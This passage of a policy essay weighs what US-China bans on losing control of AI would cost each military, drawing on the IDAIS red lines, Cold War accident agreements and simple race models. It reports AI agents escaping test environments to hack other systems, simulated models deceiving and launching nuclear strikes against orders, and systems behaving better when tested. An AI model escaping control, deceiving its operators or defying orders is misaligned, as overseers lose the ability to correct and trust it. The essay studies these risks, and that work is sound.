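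Several people who took part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries in 2026 made similar arguments. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing that April, during which they presented loss of control as a danger neither country can manage alone. They write that common cause on such risks "is not a concession" but a strategic choice. Mark Beall knew what armed forces wanted from AI because he had been the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

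Chinese scholars have made similar arguments. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 rounds of talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. Sun Chenghao's essay lists loss of control as a cross-border risk and suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers". In May of that year, CICIR, a Beijing foreign policy institute, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

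These writers all wanted the talks to succeed, and none of them spoke for a military. They make a good case that both countries want to avoid the same outcome. But a ban has to restrict something people or machines do before that outcome occurs, and that restriction may have military drawbacks, as the precautions against accidental nuclear war do.

### Coupling

A ban on losing control of AI could weaken a military because armed forces may want the same abilities that create the risk. Coupling is the degree to which the dangerous abilities and the militarily useful ones are the same. An underwater drone that is out of radio contact for weeks has to plan, work around failures and keep going without help. An AI system that can do all this is also harder to stop if it starts to pursue the wrong aim. When coupling is high, a rule strict enough to remove the danger also removes the weapon. A ban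 takes away nothing useful when coupling is low, as with a system that falsifies its own records to fool its operators.

Coupling would remain a problem even if inspectors could see everything, because a machine's useful ability may also be its dangerous one. It differs from the problem Vaynman and Volpe studied, which is how to distinguish military technology from civilian technology.

A country would give up far more by limiting what AI can do in general than by limiting one weapon, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study of the threat from Chinese AI, observes that China's economy, armed forces and surveillance system all draw on the same research, talent and computing power, so a breakthrough in one helps the others. Much the same is true of the American economy and armed forces.

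### A model both feared and guarded

Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, shows that an AI model can be both dangerous and valuable. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, this group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

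The US government also wanted the model for attack. In early June the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, on the reasoning that America's adversaries would use such tools too (relayed by Tom's Hardware in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Later that month a US official said Mythos had found flaws in classified American systems during a government test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The skill that made the model useful against China could therefore also expose American secrets or help protect them.

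On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals away from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for every customer, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, citing Reuters, attributed the order to fear that Chinese and Russian military intelligence would exploit the models. The department's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses but did not explain which uses it had in mind, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

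Washington soon relaxed the order, as Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 July in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Two weeks later, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the controls no longer applied to Fable 5, but only approved American users could access Mythos 5.

The order is weaker evidence of military value than the reported NSA operations. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had given no public reason for it. Anthropic understood the concern to be about ways to bypass its safety controls, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting the company over their earlier dispute. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that White House limits also cut off parts of the NSA, so officials evidently cared about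 more than military advantage.

Most of these decisions concerned misuse by people, not loss of control. But some of the skills that people could misuse are also skills an AI system needs to escape its operators. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that hacked into other systems had first got out of their test environments. A model that could not find and exploit software flaws would be much less likely to do this, but it would also be of little interest to the NSA.

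### Five proposed lines

What a military would give up under a ban depends on the ban's wording. The most useful text is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing that March for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The founders of this series of meetings include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposes five red lines. Three of them, on replication or improvement, cyberattacks and deception, restrict what a system is *able* to do. This is more demanding than restricting what it does, because a military would have to give up the ability even if its officers had the system firmly under control.

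The first line would forbid any system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Armed forces have a use for software that copies itself. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, spread from computer to computer until it reached the equipment running Iran's uranium centrifuges. It also infected many computers elsewhere, although its makers had programmed it to stop spreading on a set date. Stuxnet was not an AI system and could do only what its programmers had written. An AI agent that copied itself could look for new ways to spread, and defenders would find it much harder to remove.

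A military has less reason to send its most capable models into enemy networks, because the enemy could capture a copy and use it. A rule against copying such a model onto any computer the model's operators had not approved would therefore take little away from the military. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers are more tempting to use this way, so a rule that covered them would take away more.

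Self-improvement is much more central to the race. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, including work on the models that will replace it, and IDAIS counts creating a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement. TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, has also questioned whether the technology's speed and direction may exceed human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

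The faster AI research goes, the greater the disadvantage of requiring human approval. Suppose AI agents need ten days to design and test an improvement, and a human review adds two days, or a fifth more time. If the agents come to need only one day, the same review triples the time. In 30 days, a laboratory that reviewed everything would make 10 improvements, while a rival that skipped the reviews would make 30. A lighter rule might require a person to approve only the largest training runs, which managers have to approve anyway because of the money and computing power involved. But the scientists also asked for human *assistance*, and requiring people to do part of the work becomes a greater disadvantage as AI gets better at it.

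The statement's second line, on power-seeking, forbids an AI system to increase its power "unduly" but gives no test for the word. No military wants a system that gathers power for itself, but some may want one that gathers resources for their side, for instance by taking over enemy computers. A narrower rule could limit a system to the computers, money and access its operators assigned, and forbid it to change its own permissions or resist a shutdown. Armies would want an exception to the shutdown rule, because an enemy could forge the signal and switch off a drone that obeyed every shutdown command. Coded signals would solve most of this problem, as long as the drone could receive them.

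Such a rule would miss another way AI could gain power in an army, because officers might hand it over. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, warns that a very fast battlefield could move too fast for human commanders or "seduce" them. An AI system that gained influence this way would not have sought it, so the second line might not apply.

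The third line would stop AI from substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Taken literally, it covers the government laboratories that design American and Chinese nuclear warheads, and neither country is likely to accept that. A rule that covered only help to private groups would take almost nothing away from either military, since neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons. Xiao Qian wrote that neither country benefits from a future with this danger or with AI-assisted cyberattacks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that an agreement could start with screening synthetic DNA or with safeguards on models.

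The main cost of the third line would be commercial. Nearly all Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download and alter them, including by removing their safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see American pressure to restrict these models as an attempt to hold back its industry. A government with a secret biological weapons programme, as the Soviet Union had, would also want AI's help for itself.

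The fourth line, which would forbid any system able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", is the most closely tied to military capability. In March 2026 Beijing protested at reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power facilities, to prepare for wartime attacks (Zhao 2026, *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms*). Remler judges that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Banning the ability would hurt defence too, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner.

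A narrower rule could require a person to approve each attack, or put some targets, such as nuclear command systems, off limits. Armed forces would keep most of what they want, but a system that escaped control would still have the dangerous ability.

The scientists' emphasis had changed by 2026. At a meeting in London, they warned that private groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They now prioritized protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on advanced models and testing them better, all measures for dealing with AI that already has such abilities.

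The fifth line forbids systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross the other lines. This rules out almost nothing an army wants, because no commander wants to be deceived by his own equipment. Armies could still use AI to deceive their enemies, for example by planning feints or operating decoys. The exception is that a government might like its systems to hide what they can do from foreign inspectors, which the line forbids by including regulators.

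It is less certain that developers can train a system to deceive the enemy and still rely on it to be honest with its own side. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations of 12 models in which models deceived without being told to and even launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models may behave differently in a real command post, but the results give an army little reason to assume they will be honest.

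| Line | What a military might want | Danger | Narrower rule | Would it separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Software that spreads through enemy networks | Copies that nobody can find or remove | No copying of advanced models onto unapproved computers | Mostly |
| Self-improvement | Faster research than the rival | Systems that change faster than people can check them | Human approval of large training runs | Partly, and less as research speeds up |
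| Power-seeking | Systems that gather resources for their own side | Systems that take access or resist a shutdown | Use of assigned resources only | Mostly |
| Weapons assistance | Help with designing nuclear warheads | Mass killing by small groups | No help to private groups | Yes, at a commercial cost |
| Cyberattack | Spying, sabotage and defence | Attacks that nobody ordered | Human approval of attacks and targets | Partly, since the ability remains |
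| Deception | Deceiving the enemy | Operators who misjudge their own system | No deception of a system's own side | Only if training is reliable |

### Is control itself a military advantage?

Coupling can also help a ban, because armed forces want weapons they can control, and a poorly controlled system may even follow the enemy's instructions. Remler reports that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models. An army that made its agents more reliable would improve its weapons, so it might do this without any agreement.

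Similarly, in 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could set them off without authority from above. No treaty required the locks, and the government wanted them for its own reasons. Some officers, though, worried that they might be unable to fire in a war if the codes didn't arrive.

If control of AI benefits both sides, they might share methods for achieving it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* suggests that states could share techniques that reliably stop a system from copying or improving itself without approval, as long as doing so reveals nothing sensitive. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to declare research on control and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) a public good. But better methods would also make a rival's weapons more dependable,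 so a country might decide that the lower risk of an accident was not worth strengthening its rival, which is the relative-gains problem again.

A military that values control over its AI systems may also be unable to achieve it. Fujimoto and Benz argue that current safety methods cannot guarantee that the most advanced models will behave reliably in military use. Arms inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted, but no comparable test can yet show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

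How much a ban would hold a military back therefore depends on how good alignment methods become. If the methods are reliable, a state could obey most of the lines and still have systems that do the work it wants, but if they are poor, it could obey only by giving up useful abilities or slowing down. The ban would therefore restrict states least when it was least needed. Gray said much the same of arms control, but he attributed it to hostility between states, whereas here the cause would be the state of the technology.

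### Why both might race anyway

A military that values control may still field a system before it is sure it can control it, if it expects its rival to do the same. Qi writes that neither side is willing to appear weak in military AI, and that the two could "win the race but lose security". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues, in a commentary summarised by aisafetychina, that each country's search for security through technological advantage may leave both less secure.

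An invented example shows how two states can both prefer safety and still race. Each state can develop military AI carefully or fast. If one goes fast while the other is careful, the fast one gains a lead worth 20 and the other loses 20. Careful development carries no risk of disaster, but each state that goes fast has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system. Each state would then lose 100, whichever of them caused the disaster. If only one state goes fast, the expected loss from disaster is 10 for each. If both do, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the expected loss is 19 for each. Each cell in the table shows State A's result first and State B's second.

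| | State B is careful | State B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | 0, 0 | −30, 10 |
| **State A goes fast** | 10, −30 | −19, −19 |

Each state does better by going fast whatever the other does, since 10 is better than 0 and −19 is better than −30. Both therefore go fast and end up with −19, although both would rather have 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in the tariff model. In the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) finds the same structure in AI development as a whole.

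A promise not to lose control would change none of these numbers, because the states choose how fast to go, not whether a disaster happens. A rule would have to restrict their speed to make them safer.

The example also shows how pressure changes what leaders will accept. Let A be the value of a lead, p the risk of disaster from going fast, and D the cost of the disaster. Going fast against a careful rival pays if

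A > pD

and going fast against a fast rival pays if

A > p(1 − p)D

With A at 20, p at 0.1 and D at 100, both conditions hold, since 20 is more than 10 and more than 9. In a calm year a lead might be worth only 5, in which case neither condition would hold and both states would be careful. In a crisis the same leaders may accept a risk they would have refused a year earlier, even though the technology has not changed.

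Much depends on whether states want to get ahead or only fear falling behind. Suppose a lead adds nothing to a state's payoff, but falling behind still lowers it by 20. Going fast against a careful rival then yields −10, so each state would be careful if it trusted the other. It would need to be only about 52 per cent sure that its rival was careful, far less than the 87.5 per cent that the stag hunters needed, and talks between the two governments could plausibly make it that confident. Qi is more pessimistic. He argues that both countries hope to use the technology to change the status quo in their favour, not just preserve it, in which case the payoffs in the first table apply again.

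Better alignment methods can lower or raise the chance of disaster, depending on how much a lead is worth. When a lead is worth 20, cutting the risk of going fast from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lowers the overall chance of disaster from 19 per cent to about 2 per cent. When a lead is worth 5, the same improvement leads two states that would otherwise be careful to race, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 2 per cent.

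The evidence that real states behave like this is suggestive at best. Dasdan points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about rules for such weapons. That shows how quickly armies adopt a useful weapon in wartime, but not that they accept weapons they can't control. China and the US share fears about AI, including loss of control in military systems, but these fears have rarely led to practical cooperation, according to China-US Focus. According to a paper from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings, Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat. Both patterns match what the table would predict, but ordinary mistrust could also explain them.

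The threat of punishment that enforces the tariff treaty is harder to use with AI. A state may not be able to see that its rival has skipped safety tests, and if a lead proved decisive, the loser might never be able to retaliate. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a harsher proposal, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival AI project that seems to aim at dominance. If the threat were believable, it would reduce the value of a lead and so the temptation to race, but the sabotage might start a war.

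### What each line would cost

Three of the narrower rules would barely weaken either country's armed forces today: those against copying advanced models onto unapproved computers, against systems that take resources or permissions their operators did not assign, and against helping private groups build weapons of mass destruction. If the selection version of the sceptics' claim is right, governments will agree on these first.

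The line on cyberattacks would constrain militaries the most. Both countries reportedly want the ability it forbids, and they also need it for defence. Requiring people to assist in every improvement to an AI system would also constrain them, and increasingly so as the machines got faster. Neither government is likely to accept either rule as the scientists wrote it.

How much the remaining rules would weaken an army depends on AI alignment. An army could accept having people approve large training runs if trustworthy automatic checks kept the reviews short, and having officers approve each cyberattack if the system reported its plans honestly and kept to them. A ban on systems that deceive their own side would take away nothing an army wants, but without reliable alignment methods, the army might be able to obey it only by keeping its most capable systems out of service.

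Even the rules that barely constrain a military today could constrain it more if conditions changed. For example, a country whose data centres were under attack might want its best model to copy itself somewhere safe without waiting for permission.

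## What can states promise about an outcome that nobody intends?

A government can keep a promise not to build a weapon by not building it, but a single mistake in a laboratory may break a promise never to lose control of AI, however sincere the promise was. A careless government can sign such a promise as easily as a careful one, since neither plans to lose control. As with accidental nuclear war, only precautions make loss of control less likely, and any military disadvantage comes from those precautions.

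A ban on an accident is also harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a forbidden missile before anyone fires it, but they may find no violation here until the accident happens. The threat of punishment can make a government more careful, but after an accident it gives the government a reason to hide what went wrong.

### Result, conduct and care

An obligation of result requires a state to ensure that something does or does not happen. An obligation of conduct requires it to take specified steps or reasonable care. A state that has promised to prevent an accident breaks its promise if the accident happens, however careful it was. A state that has promised only conduct breaks its promise only if it fails to take those steps or that care, whether or not an accident happens.

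Courts do not always agree on which duties are obligations of result and which are obligations of conduct. In a July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice counted a duty to adopt national policies as an obligation of result but a duty to cooperate on technology as one of conduct, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*. For a rule about accidents, this classification matters less than whether the duty is definite. A state cannot guarantee that an accident will never happen, but it can guarantee that it will pass a law, run a test or make a telephone call, and others can often tell whether it did.

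When lawyers can't list every step in advance, they usually ask for due diligence, a duty to take reasonable care. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), gives one of the fullest explanations of this duty. Under the opinion, governments that sponsor companies mining the deep ocean floor must adopt suitable rules and enforce them. They do not have to guarantee that no harm will occur, but riskier activities demand more care, and the standard can rise as scientists learn more. A government also fails in its duty if it ignores plausible signs of danger because the evidence is incomplete.

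By that standard, a government that ignored reports of AI agents breaking out of their test environments would be at fault even if the agents had done no damage. But the tribunal conceded that what due diligence requires is hard to describe precisely, and rivals are likely to disagree about it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so each would probably judge for itself whether it had taken enough care.

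### Warning a rival about nuclear accidents

In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a vague duty of care and definite duties to warn each other. Each side promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons only "as it deems necessary", so neither had to change anything.

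The duties to warn were more specific. Each side had to tell the other about accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could create a risk of war. It also had to give advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond its territory towards the other.

Launch notices gave away little, because the other side would probably see the launch anyway. They also became routine. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, they agreed to send the notices through the centers, according to a protocol circulated by the United Nations.

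Reporting a false alarm is harder, because it reveals a weakness in a state's warning system. In November 1979 a training program loaded by mistake made American computers show a large Soviet missile attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter about it days later. In September 1983 Soviet satellites falsely reported American missile launches, and Moscow kept the incident secret for years. Neither government is known to have used the agreement to warn the other at the time. The agreement let each state judge whether its own alarm created a risk of war, and each could argue that the alarm had passed too quickly to do so.

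### Rules for ships

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required more of both armed forces, because it restricted things that captains and pilots did on purpose. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a decade of deliberate bumping, mock attacks and low passes. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several passes close to an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the bomber. Neither side wanted a collision to start a war, but both found harassment useful.

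The agreement does more than ban collisions. It forbids simulated attacks and requires ships watching the other navy to keep a safe distance. It also provides for a yearly meeting to discuss complaints. As FAS points out, it does not affect either navy's size or weapons, but both gave up a way to intimidate each other and to practise attacks on real targets.

Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. During the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between the two navies. Relations had been improving, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

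The agreement also seems to have helped when relations were bad. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the United States accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days around one ship, the *Harlan County*, in April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the American delegation went to Moscow in May as planned. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet crews had stopped practices the Americans complained about at these meetings, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

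That September the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, and its navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped, according to an American admiral quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). Most of this evidence comes from American officers, some of whom had helped run the agreement, but they describe specific changes in behaviour on both sides.

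Dangerous encounters continued after the agreement. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed, and in 2016 Russian aircraft flew very close to an American destroyer in the Baltic. But the two navies still held their annual meeting in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021).

Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China, partly because most Chinese harassment came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which a deal between navies would not cover. An AI agreement between armed forces would have the same gap, because private companies train the most capable models. AI accidents are also harder for a rival to see. A captain knows when another ship cuts across his bow, but a government might never hear that an AI had escaped control inside a foreign data centre.

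### Paying for a fallen satellite

States can also agree on who pays for the damage from a dangerous activity instead of restricting it. Under the space liability convention of 1972, a state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was careful. The convention does not specify what precautions the state must take.

Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978. It scattered radioactive material over 124,000 square kilometres, according to a Canadian government page, *COSMOS 954*. In its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning and had taken months to answer urgent questions about the reactor.

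Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, put the total cost of the search and clean-up at nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed only its extra expenses, about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without expressly admitting liability. Canada had turned down a Soviet offer to help with the clean-up. Schwartz and Berlin think Moscow may have worried that the searchers wanted to learn how the satellite was built, though they found no evidence that much of the money went on spying.

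The Soviet Union used these satellites to track American warships, so C$3 million was a small price for keeping them. It resumed launches in 1980 with a redesign meant to make the reactor core burn up high in the atmosphere. The crash clearly prompted the change, but the embarrassment and the technical failure probably mattered more than the prospect of paying compensation.

A similar compensation rule for AI would let armed forces keep every system they wanted. It might make states somewhat more careful if investigators could trace an escaped system to the country it came from, but compensation would be of little use after a disaster too large for any state to pay for.

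### After Chernobyl

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for more than two days. By then, workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification, which took effect a month later. It requires a state to promptly report an accident that may send a significant amount of radiation across a border.

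The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", according to the United Nations' summary, so it includes military reactors. It lets states choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them.

Later accidents show how easily a state can stay silent. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the probable source to the area around Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, but Russia denied that the release came from there. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. American officials suspected a nuclear-powered missile, and Russia gave incomplete and conflicting accounts. Neither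 case clearly violated the convention, because the radiation that reached other countries may have been too weak to trigger the duty to report. The 2019 case also involved military secrets, so Russia had another reason to say little.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety aims to prevent accidents. Members must assess the safety of their plants, keep their regulator separate from organisations that promote nuclear power, and send regular reports for other members to review. The convention covers only civilian power plants on land, so it places no limits on armed forces. Even so, its duty to shut down unsafe plants is weak. A government that cannot upgrade an unsafe plant should close it "as soon as practically possible", but may take its energy needs and the economic impact into account. Ukraine kept the last working reactor at Chernobyl running until December 2000, and closed it after Western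 governments had promised financial help. After the Fukushima disaster, Switzerland proposed adding stricter binding rules to the convention, but the United States and others opposed them, and in 2015 members settled for a declaration.

### From one sentence to six duties

Suppose the United States and China agree that "no state shall allow an AI system to escape human control". If an American company's agent copied itself onto computers in another country, the US government could say that it had not *allowed* this, and that the system was still under human control because an engineer could, in principle, switch it off. To make the rule useful, negotiators would have to turn it into duties that a government could clearly keep or break. The wordings below are invented.

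| Duty | Possible wording | Military cost | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The rules cover any system trained with more than an agreed amount of computing | None by itself | Large data centres and their power use, but not what the chips are doing |
| Tests before use | The system must complete 3,000 simulated missions without trying to evade its controls | Delay, and a risk of revealing what the system can do | Whether tests took place, if inspectors attend |
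| Secure computing | The system may run only on approved computers | Low in a laboratory, higher in the field | Buildings and equipment, with visits |
| Incident notice | A government must call within 24 hours if a system gains access to outside computers without permission | A rival may learn about a flaw before anyone fixes it | Incidents that reach its own networks or the press |
| Authority to shut down | A named official must have the legal power and technical means to stop the system | Low in a laboratory, high if an enemy could forge the order | The law, and a demonstration |
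| Halt | Nobody may use a system that has failed until a corrected version passes | High, above all in a crisis | Very little without inspectors at data centres and bases |

The two governments would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, or give somebody else the authority to do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained just below a fixed threshold in four years' time would be as capable as one that needs 81 times as much computing today.

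The number of tests depends on how much risk the governments will accept. Suppose they want to exclude any system that tries to evade its controls in one mission out of every 1,000, or more often. The chance that a system with exactly that failure rate would complete 3,000 independent tests without a failure is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so such a system would fail about 95 per cent of the time. But the 5 per cent that got through would still misbehave about ten times in 10,000 real missions. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system doesn't behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it.

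The first five duties let an army keep its system, but a halt might force it to do without air defences or planning tools it depended on. Because of coupling, the ability that caused the failure might also be the one the army wanted most. Governments would probably ask for an exception for emergencies, which is when they would be most tempted to use a system that had failed. The nuclear safety convention is similar, in that its duty to close a plant is loosest when closing it would cause hardship.

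Both governments would also need laws that bind their own companies, and a rival could read those laws. A general duty of due diligence could cover dangers the list missed, but it could not replace the list, because each government would be free to decide that it had been careful enough.

### From a phone call to a halt

The existing proposals range from undemanding measures such as incident notification, which the American and Chinese governments have already agreed to in outline, to a much more demanding draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, also describe one possible way to reach such a treaty in stages.

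In the first stage, the two countries would declare that they will not be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and would start tracking chips and research at home. In the second, officials would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems, and notify each other before the largest training runs. They would negotiate binding limits only in the third stage.

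The order does not closely match how much each promise would disadvantage a military. A promise not to attack power grids with AI would remove an option the Pentagon was reportedly preparing, and would do little to stop a system escaping its operators. Giving notice of a training run would probably disadvantage an army less and be more relevant to loss of control, though the rival would learn when to expect a stronger model.

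The full treaty would require states to give up far more. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that it would prohibit any new training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that many. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into monitored buildings. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier.

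Armies could keep using existing models but would not get the stronger ones they expected. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. As a last resort, the treaty would allow members to attack facilities that were developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up America's lead in AI and could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and no government has adopted it either.

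MIRI accepts that states want the benefits of AI and do not want to fall behind. The precautions it thinks necessary would therefore require sacrifices from them, even though nobody wants the outcome those precautions are meant to prevent.

### Where should governments start?

The best argument for starting with measures that require little sacrifice is that governments might accept them now. The annual meetings held under the Incidents at Sea agreement gave both navies a way to change dangerous habits, even when relations were poor, though the agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. Eleven other NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Regular reports of AI incidents could likewise show which failures are common and help the two governments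 agree on definitions. They might also persuade sceptical leaders that stronger rules are worth the sacrifice.

Scher and colleagues accept the need for early steps but argue that only a halt would prevent the outcome they fear. They think developers are unlikely to learn how to control superintelligence before somebody builds it, and that people might not get a second chance. If they are right, an incident notice would arrive too late to help, and a state that tested its systems carefully might still be wrong about them. One country could not solve the problem alone, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

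They also think delay would make a halt harder to enforce. If the computing needed for a given model keeps falling threefold each year, then in three years about 0.6 of an H100 could do the work that 16 do now. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to worry about groups of two to six home computers. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to stop before AI can do much of AI development, because after that point governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI already does a growing share of AI research, so their draft may no longer be strict enough for its purpose.

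The choice between a small agreement and a halt depends largely on whether serious accidents would come with warnings. Suppose a small agreement has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and would cut the risk of disaster by 10 per cent, because governments would learn from minor accidents, while a halt has a 2 per cent chance of acceptance and would cut the risk by 90 per cent. The expected reduction is then 8 per cent for the small agreement and 1.8 per cent for the halt. If the first serious escape would be sudden and irreversible, the small agreement might cut the risk by only 1 per cent, and its expected reduction would fall to 0.8 per cent, less than the halt's.

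Governments can also pursue both, so it matters how the small agreement would affect the chance of a halt. In the pessimistic case, if the agreement raised that chance from 2 to 5 per cent, the two together would cut the expected risk by roughly 5.3 per cent. If it made leaders complacent and lowered the chance to 0.5 per cent, the cut would be only about 1.25 per cent, and governments would have done better to press for the halt alone. Past agreements on accidents led to more meetings, more members and better channels for warnings, but none of the five led rivals to give up a weapon they valued.
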